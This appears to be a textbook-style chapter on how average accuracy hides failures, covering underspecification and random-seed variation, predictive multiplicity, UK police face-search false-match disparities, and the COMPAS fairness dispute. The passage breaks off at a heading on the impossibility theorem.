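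*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives another case in which an average hides a failure. It tests text classifiers on data where a cue about an actor agrees with the label, is absent, or contradicts it. An ordinarily trained model had accuracies of 0.870, 0.759 and 0.574 respectively, while a model trained to ignore unstable cues had 0.726, 0.716 and 0.671. The ordinary model has the higher unweighted average, 0.73 to 0.70, but does much worse when the cue contradicts the label.

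In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), two fake news detectors have almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. A third averages 88.65% but scores 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science stories.

Developers who can't afford to label new data sometimes estimate a model's accuracy on it from the model's confidence, or from how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail when the mix of subgroups changes and a model can use a strong link between subgroup and label as a shortcut. When the researchers tried five of the methods on subgroups without such a link, four ranked models reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.92, while the fifth reached only 0.28 to 0.51. The estimates are therefore least reliable when the shortcut a model relies on no longer works in the new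 data.

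## Models with equal accuracy that behave differently

Most of the experiments in the previous section compared models with different designs or training times. But even a single design and dataset can produce many different models, because training involves chance. A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Changing the seed produces a different model, usually with almost the same test accuracy, and developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable.

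D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested that assumption at Google in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They use "pipeline" for the full procedure of training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, even though they may behave very differently in use.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the real world. The COVID-19 X-ray collections had such a mismatch, and every network DeGrave and colleagues trained on them performed worse on data from elsewhere. In an underspecified pipeline, the same data and code can produce a sound or an unsound model depending on the random seed.

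### An epidemic with two unknowns

The study's simplest example has no neural network in it. A standard epidemic model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − I / D

dR/dt = I / D

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. A forecaster looks for the β and D that best fit the infections seen so far.

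Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early data are enough to estimate this rate but give almost no information about β and D separately. The table shows three settings with the same growth of about 10% a day. The peaks are calculated from the equations, assuming that nearly everyone is susceptible at the start.

| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak |
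|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5% of the population |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30% |

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic that followed their model's equations exactly, so the model itself was correct. Yet settings that fitted the early infections equally well predicted peaks ranging from 15,000 to 300,000 people ill at once in a city of a million. The settings the computer returned depended on where its search began.

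Holding back some of the early days as a test set would not help the forecaster choose among the three settings, because all three fit those days too. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as infection counts from later in the epidemic or a separate study of how long patients stay infectious.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

To look for the same problem in real systems, the researchers trained many copies of a model, changing only the random seed, and checked that the copies had nearly equal test accuracy. They then ran stress tests, which change one condition to see whether a model's behaviour holds.

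In the photograph experiments, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. Four of the stress tests altered the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

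| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. If their accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images, compared with half a point on the ordinary test. The spread was much smaller for brightness changes and ObjectNet, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the test condition.

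Models with similar average accuracy can also give different answers on the same images. The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two of them typically gave different labels to about half of its images.

### Eyes, skin, language and kidneys

The researchers repeated the experiment with models that detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. Copies with similar results on the ordinary test differed more than those results would suggest when tested on a camera type missing from the training data. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic using the fifth type could therefore get trustworthy probabilities from one copy and misleading ones from the other.

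Similarly, the overall accuracy of a model that recognises skin conditions hardly changed with the seed, but its accuracy within some skin types, grouped by tone and response to sunlight, varied more. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes both medical systems as research precursors that had been checked only on randomly held-out data, so the results don't show that any product in clinical use had this fault.

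The random seed affected how much versions of BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks, relied on associations between gender and occupation. In models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, the seed affected how much they relied on hospital routine instead of the patient's physiology. When researchers altered the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in the records, the number of decisions that flipped depended on the seed. Epic's first sepsis model had a comparable weakness in its use of antibiotic orders, but among the kidney models the weakness could be much stronger in one copy than in another.

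### Why more cases from the same hospital don't settle it

Collecting a bigger test set and keeping the copy that scores highest usually achieves little, as Jordan (2023) shows in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained one network 60,000 times on the small images of CIFAR-10, and the highest- and lowest-scoring copies differed by 1.4 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the copies that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. Their lead on the first half came almost entirely from which images happened to be in it.

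For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan derives a formula for how much the copies' scores vary on a test set of n cases:

variance ≈ error rate / (2n) + variance in true accuracy

The formula assumes that the share of copies choosing an answer matches how often that answer is right, which holds approximately in practice. If every copy has a true accuracy of 0.82 at a hospital and is tested on 1,000 patients there, the copies' scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.18 / 2,000), or about one percentage point. With 100,000 patients, the standard deviation falls to about a tenth of a point, because the copies' true accuracies are the same.

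Testing on more patients from the same hospital can't expose a model that relies on a shortcut such as the referring clinic's code, because the shortcut keeps working there. A stress test can expose it, for instance by changing only the code in a patient's record and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

Jordan's own results show real differences between networks once the test data change. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the usual test images and 0.257 on sketches of the same categories. Jordan could not explain why the networks varied more on sketches.

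The ordinary test does sometimes help. When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Some runs had gone badly, and a developer could find and discard them with ordinary held-out data.

### One patient, two answers

Equally accurate models can give the same person different answers, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two independently trained copies of a model often disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that this holds when the copies are well calibrated as a group.

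If two copies of a model each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients with an accuracy of 0.82, and they disagree about roughly 180 patients, each copy is right about 90 of those. Both are right about another 730 patients and wrong about the remaining 90. The hospital would get the same accuracy from either copy, but 180 patients would get a different result depending on which one it installed.

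Lockfisch and colleagues measured this on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network, they trained 50 copies. The copies started from the same ImageNet-trained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They counted a case as unstable if the 50 copies did not all agree. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

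One dissenting copy out of 50 is enough to make a case unstable, so two copies picked at random would disagree much less often than the 50% figure suggests. The ultrasound collection was also very small, with 546 training images and 156 test images.

Whether the copies count as equally accurate also depends on the statistical test. Using separate confidence intervals, Lockfisch and colleagues could tell almost none of them apart. With McNemar's test, which is more sensitive because it counts only disagreements between two copies, they found just 12% of the other copies of one network indistinguishable from the best one on abdominal CT scans. Some of that gap comes from comparing the others with the luckiest of 50 copies.

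Credit is the usual example outside medicine. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that if one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the applicant may have grounds to question the decision. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that when good models strongly disagree about a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person. It proposes measuring this disagreement when applying the EU's AI law, possibly during audits. Auditors would first have to find a suitable set of comparable models, which is technically difficult.

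Lockfisch and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is a moral problem only if the person has a right to a non-arbitrary one. Variety among models can also protect people, since an applicant refused by one lender's model may be accepted by another's. Lockfisch and colleagues answer that patients do have such a right, because they are entitled to consistent treatment based on evidence.

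### Whether large pretrained models reduce the problem

Pretraining on broad data helped in the Google experiment, where BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test. But the BiT copies still varied in accuracy by 1.9 points when the contrast changed, more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

A model's size seems to matter less for stability than the accuracy it adds. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters (adjustable weights) with one of 19.5 million. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable cases grew by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy stayed at about 83% and the overall share of stable cases barely changed, but about 5% of cases switched between stable and unstable, so the upgrade still changed which patients would get an arbitrary answer.

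Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of copies of language models trained with different random seeds. Somewhat encouragingly, copies of larger models grew more alike again late in training after an earlier period of divergence, while copies of smaller models never grew more alike again. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs so that others could study such differences, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

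Models that predict ordinary text similarly can still behave differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seed, and their final prediction errors were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

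On new examples of the same kind, the median accuracy was 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30 on these mixed examples, and the 27 models with the lowest pretraining error included only two of those 15. Accuracy on the familiar examples correlated moderately with accuracy on the mixed ones (0.51), but most models scored so close to the maximum on the familiar examples that those scores were little use for choosing between them.

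Yang and Park traced the difference to each model's internal map of the cities. Training a poor model to imitate a good one's internal map raised its accuracy on mixed examples to about 0.28. Training it to imitate the good model's outputs left it at 0.07, although the two then gave more similar answers on ordinary text. These were tiny models in an artificial world, but the same kind of transfer also improved the 160- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of real language models.

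Evidence from larger models is more limited. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Two of the runs had average scores of 76.2 and 68.7, and scores varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek. The ordinary score therefore varied while one of the intended behaviours stayed the same, the reverse of the pattern in the Google study, so it's hard to predict which properties will change with the seed.

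*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. A version of Qwen3 ten times the size of another beat it by only 0.014 nats (a unit of prediction error) on familiar experiments, the usual test, but by 0.104 nats on new ones. A developer who looked only at the familiar experiments might reasonably have picked the smaller, cheaper model.

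### Choosing, averaging and constraining

If the copies are equally accurate, a developer can choose between them on other grounds with almost no loss of accuracy. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes using fairness or robustness as the extra criterion. The best available copy limits the gain. Among the 50 ResNet-50 copies, the best would probably classify about 25% of pixelated images correctly, compared with an average of 19.7%. An average BiT copy classified 55.5% correctly. When every copy performs poorly, the developer has to change the pipeline.

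Another common remedy is to combine several copies, for example by taking the majority answer. A stricter version gives an answer only when all copies agree and refers other cases to a person. With the two copies described above, a doctor would review the 180 patients on whom they disagree, and accuracy on the other 820 would rise to 730/820, or 0.89. The 90 patients whom both copies misclassify would not be flagged for review.

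Lockfisch and colleagues found both effects with groups of two, five and ten copies. Requiring agreement generally made the remaining answers more accurate and more stable, but the answers for some chest X-rays were wrong every time. The researchers suspect that the copies had learned the same biases. Averaging reduces errors that vary with the seed, so it may not remove a shortcut that nearly every copy has learned.

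Developers can also constrain training so that the important behaviour isn't left to chance. D'Amour and Heller suggest pretraining, altering training images to match expected conditions, or building in known causes and effects. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* presents a method that trains several models and constrains them to find different predictive features, many of which ordinary training misses. The method can show that several explanations fit the data, but someone still has to decide which is acceptable, because accuracy on familiar data can't identify the best model for new data without further assumptions.

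All of these choices depend on knowing what data the model will receive in use. The Google researchers could test a fifth camera type because they had images from one. If a hospital later buys a sixth type, the earlier result won't show which copy of the model handles it best. D'Amour and Heller expect developers to keep revising their stress tests as the requirements and the world change.

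## Police face searches with unequal false matches

Face recognition software can work well on average and badly for some groups. In December 2025 the British government published a test that found this problem in software police across the country were already using.

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, a phone or social media, they can search for the face in the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained, whether or not a court later convicted them. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

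The software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, scores each photograph in the database for its similarity to the suspect's face and lists the closest ones. Police can limit the list to photographs that score above a threshold they set. A trained operator looks through these candidates and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer. The Home Office tells officers to treat a match as intelligence and to look for other evidence before they act on it. If the software lists the wrong person and nobody notices, police may investigate someone who has nothing to do with the crime.

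### Earlier evidence of unequal errors

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, a difference that their overall accuracy had hidden. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, so the study couldn't show how often a police search would pick the wrong face.

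The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching programs. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a company that sells such software, NIST found that false positives can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. Another of the company's articles, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), cites the Federation of American Scientists as reporting that in March 2025 even the best-performing system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That figure compares the most and least affected of many groups, so the typical gap is probably much smaller.

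### Hits and false matches

The true positive identification rate, or hit rate, is the share of searches for people whose photograph is in the database in which the software lists the right person. In searches for people who aren't in the database, any candidate is wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches in which at least one candidate scores above the threshold.

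The hit rate corresponds to sensitivity, and the false positive identification rate corresponds to one minus specificity. Evaluators measure them on separate sets of searches, so a high hit rate does not rule out frequent false matches. For example, a program that listed every photograph in the database would have a hit rate of 100%, but it would also return false matches for anyone not in the database.

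The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured both rates for the Cognitec software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, selfies and other photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from acting agencies. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

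With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table gives the results at five thresholds as percentages. The rows below the hit rate show false positive identification rates.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, everyone | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
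| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the hit rate by less than one percentage point but makes false positives 12 times as common. At 0.70, nearly three quarters of searches for a Black woman who is not in the database match her to someone else.

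At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

False matches appear nearly 140 times as common for Black people (5.5 divided by 0.04), but that ratio is unreliable. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if only one of the 168 white volunteers had been falsely matched. At lower thresholds the ratio shrinks, to about ten at 0.75 and about four at 0.70, even though the gap in percentage points keeps growing. There is clearly a gap, because chance alone would produce one as large as that at 0.80 less than once in a thousand tests.

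An overall false positive rate can hide the gap too. Suppose that 90% of searches for people not in the database are for white people and 10% are for Black people. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate would be

0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 0.036% + 0.55% ≈ 0.6%

Overall, about one in 170 searches would return a false match. The rate is one in 2,500 for white people and one in 18 for Black people, who would account for 94% of the searches with a false match.

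The number of false matches also depends on how many suspects are in the database. If 100 of 1,000 suspects are in it, a threshold of 0.75 would still find almost all of them, a hit rate of 99.5%, but about 118 of the other 900 searches would return only the wrong people.

### The setting police use

The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where the database contained one. It adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to incorrectly list people from some groups. The Home Office doesn't give the threshold.

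The laboratory measured a hit rate of 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the Home Office took its figure of above 99% from the same searches, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower. The laboratory also wrote that thresholds for comparing groups should be within the range police use, and it chose 0.80 for comparing false positives. The unequal false positive rates at 0.80 therefore probably reflect ordinary police use, and the gaps may be wider in practice.

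The size of the real database makes false matches harder to predict. It is about 105 times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk of a false match, the overall rate of 2.7% at 0.80 would become

1 − (1 − 0.027)^105 ≈ 0.94

The real rate should be lower because false matches cluster on certain faces. Still, there is little reason to expect the laboratory's 2.7% to hold in police searches.

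### Who appears on the list

A false match in these searches directly harms the person whose database photograph the software lists, not the person in the suspect's picture. Most false candidates come from the same group as the suspect, so more people tend to be wrongly suspected in groups with a high false positive rate.

The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and gender of these people, assuming that suspects had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. The table gives each group's share of arrests, calculated from the counts in the report, and its share of the top-ranked candidates in searches where every candidate is wrong.

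| | Share of arrests | Wrong candidates, no threshold | Wrong candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |

Black women make up 1% of arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. This gap is partly because the test database contained as many Black women as white men. The database police use probably doesn't, so the gap could be smaller in real searches.

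The threshold makes the shares more unequal but reduces false matches for everyone. Every search returns a candidate without a threshold, but only about 13% of these searches do with a threshold of 0.70. Per 100 searches, the number of Black women wrongly ranked first falls from about 4 to about 1, and the number of white men falls from 47 to about 4.

The laboratory points out that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the software's bias. If suspects came equally from all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong candidates at 0.70. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone they have stopped and search for the face immediately. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that 24% of the people they selected for these checks in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of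 the population.

### The threshold police raised and lowered again

Police leaders knew about the unequal error rates more than a year before the public did. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe internal documents showing that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's results in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

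The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The documents say the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and gender but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 searches with no candidates. In the laboratory, searches at even a 0.90 threshold found 92% of the people who were in the database, which suggests that most of the lost leads were false. But security cameras often produce worse pictures than the laboratory used, and a true match from a blurred picture may score too low to pass a high threshold. If that happened often, police would also have lost many correct leads. They could find out by checking how many leads from the lower threshold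 turned out to be correct.

At the higher threshold of 0.90, the laboratory found no false positives, but the hit rate still differed between groups, at 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match doesn't harm the suspect, but it may mean the victim never sees an arrest. Police therefore had to choose between leaving more cases unsolved and putting more innocent people on their lists. Error rates alone aren't enough to decide how to weigh these harms, and formal definitions of fairness don't remove the choice.

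Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to police inspectorate figures reported by CaraComp, 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, so for most of that year police had not returned to the stricter setting.

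### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check every result, and that the software makes no decisions. The department says these safeguards were in place long before the test, and that police reissued their training and guidance afterwards.

People also make mistakes when they compare faces. Policing Insight reports error rates of up to 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests of whether two pictures show the same person, and argues that software does better. Trained operators may make fewer errors than the people in those tests, but they have to judge unusually difficult pairs because the software picks out the faces in a huge database that look most like the suspect.

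The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches, and the inspectorate's report appeared in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found that some investigators didn't know the results were intelligence that needed further checks before anyone acted on it. Some made too few checks, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. The inspectors still found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

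These findings weaken the Home Office's case but don't show how often human review fails. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners also knew of no individual case of harm, but said this was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. The inspectors also found that forces don't always log their searches, so some errors would be hard to trace.

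Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said treating a match as evidence significantly increases the risk of arrests of innocent people. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on face recognition, said police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities. In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a suitable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

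### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every true match scored 3,981 or more and no false match scored above 3,051. (The two companies use different scales.) Any threshold between these scores gives every group a hit rate of 100% and no false positives.

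The Home Office told reporters that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", which is true only at some settings. At a threshold of 7,727, the hit rate was 97.4% for Asian people, 95.2% for white people and 92.5% for Black people, a statistically significant difference. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences by ethnicity and gender at that threshold were not statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women, so it could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

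The perfect result also depends on good pictures. The laboratory's photographers retook any smartphone picture that was out of focus, and the laboratory warns that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review found many Scottish custody photographs too poor to use. If true matches from blurred pictures score below 3,052 on the new system, police will have the same reason as in 2024 to lower the threshold, and false matches may return at different rates for different groups.

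Cognitec responded that police were running version 5.5 of its software when 5.9 was available. The company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

The Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the Idemia algorithm early in 2026. In a second *Summary* (2025), it promises to monitor accuracy and differences between groups while the algorithm is in use. It also promises to let police change the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy, which would again leave the threshold to police chiefs.

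Regulators want more outside scrutiny. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, said police in England and Wales were "marking their own homework" on accuracy.

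The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, proposes a law specifically for these technologies. It would create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

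## Risk scores for defendants and welfare applicants

The police face searches produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. Requiring a model to be equally accurate for everyone would not necessarily prevent such disparities, because a model can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make very different mistakes about them. A 2016 dispute over a score used in American courts showed this.

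### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, uses a questionnaire to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores and compared them with later arrest records.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The accuracy figures and base rates below are calculated from its counts.

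| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags, which equals one minus specificity. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, which equals one minus sensitivity.

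COMPAS's accuracy for Black and white defendants differed by only three percentage points. But among people with no new arrest, it flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally predictive for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal on the US courts' website, also attributes the finding to faulty statistics. ProPublica answered that the score might serve judges well but looks very different to a defendant it wrongly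 labels a future criminal.

Some of the technical objections did not matter much. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that when only high scores count, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants are three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged, so the relative gap widens.

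ProPublica made mistakes too. In the same response, it argues that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows the reverse (59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants). ProPublica relied on a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises someone's odds of a new arrest above their group's starting odds. The ratio was higher for white defendants, but they started from lower odds, so their odds were still lower after the increase.

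*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious error. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the error rates or accuracy, so the central finding still holds. But if the error rates stay the same, the correction lowers the overall positive predictive value from 0.61 to about 0.52.

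### What each side meant by fair

ProPublica asked for equal error rates, meaning that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Northpointe asked for equal positive predictive value (PPV), also called predictive parity, meaning that a flag is correct equally often in every group.

Other defenders of COMPAS pointed to calibration within groups, which means that people with the same score have the same chance of the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. When the score is a probability, the usual definition also requires it to match the actual rate of the outcome among people with that score in each group.

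A score can be calibrated without having equal PPV across groups, and vice versa. Suppose everyone above the threshold has a true risk of either 0.6 or 0.9, and the model's score equals that risk. If the flagged people in one group split evenly between the two, PPV is 0.75. If nine in ten flagged people in another group have a risk of 0.6, PPV is 0.63. The score is calibrated for both groups, but a flag is more often wrong in the second.

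### Why the error rates had to differ

The two sides' demands conflict because the base rates differ. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The model correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false positives is

N × p × sensitivity × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

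FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain the COMPAS results. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

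| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 233/500 ≈ 0.47 | 140/700 = 0.20 |

People who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups and the model flags the same share of reoffenders in each.

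The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates came from base rates. The actual rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and sensitivity for Black defendants as for white defendants, its false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 38% because of their higher base rate.

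A developer can choose which of the three quantities to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculates that matching the false positive rates while holding PPV at the white defendants' level would miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Letting PPV differ is less drastic, and Chouldechova thinks it may be preferable in some cases. A court could do this by setting a different threshold for each group, but a flag would then indicate a different level of risk depending on the defendant's race.

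Unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, flags add an average of 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6, more months for Black defendants than for white defendants.

Longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap does not prove that COMPAS treated similar people differently, because the same identity applies within any subgroup where Black and white defendants reoffend at different rates.

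### The impossibility theorem

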